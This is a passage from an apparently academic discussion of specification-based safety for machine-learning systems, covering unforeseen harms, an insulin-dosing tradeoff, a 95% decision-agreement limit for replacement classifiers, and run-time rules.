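Even an interface that met all eight requirements would protect people only from harms that someone had thought to state. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, only 20% of practitioners mentioned the well-known risk that conditions might change after training. Larger organisations miss risks too. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

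Limiting a few harms can also make others worse. In the main insulin experiment, the algorithm reduced low blood sugar but increased the time patients spent with high blood sugar. An incomplete list is therefore not always better than none.

Thomas and colleagues answer honestly that they never claimed to prevent harms the user had not considered, but this does not protect the patient from those harms. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety have to specify what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. Critics therefore cannot avoid it by going back to a single objective, which leaves out even more.

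Another reply is to state requirements broad enough to cover harms that nobody has named. Dalrymple and colleagues mention rules under which a system would have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule might suit a program that proves theorems, but not an insulin pump, whose purpose is to change what happens in someone's body.

A limit on how many decisions can change is more practical. Suppose a hospital requires a new classifier to make the same decision as the current one in at least 95% of cases. If a decision affects only the patient it concerns, the rate of any harm can rise by at most five percentage points. This is one of the few guarantees that cover harms the user hasn't foreseen. A safety test can check the requirement without labels, by running both classifiers on the same records and counting the differences. However, five points is far too many if the unforeseen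 harm is death, and a stricter limit leaves less room for improvement. The limit also preserves whatever harm the current classifier does.

AI may also help people think of more harms. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to propose specifications and criticise those that people write. This seems plausible for harms that resemble known ones, though a model trained on past discussions could miss the harms those discussions left out.

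Some harms cannot be expressed as constraints on a solution. Balayn and colleagues mention the energy used in training, poor working conditions for the people who label data, and the use of machine learning for decisions where each person deserves individual judgement. Every solution the algorithm could return may share these problems, so g cannot be used to separate good solutions from bad ones. An interface could include questions about these harms before the user uploads any data, but someone in the organisation must have the authority to stop the project.

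Run-time rules and safety tests work well together when an unforeseen harm is discovered. Staff can add a rule to an observer the same day, without retraining the model. They can then label examples of the harm, write a new constraint, and train and test a replacement model on fresh data. This limits how long the harm continues, but it doesn't prevent the injuries that revealed it.
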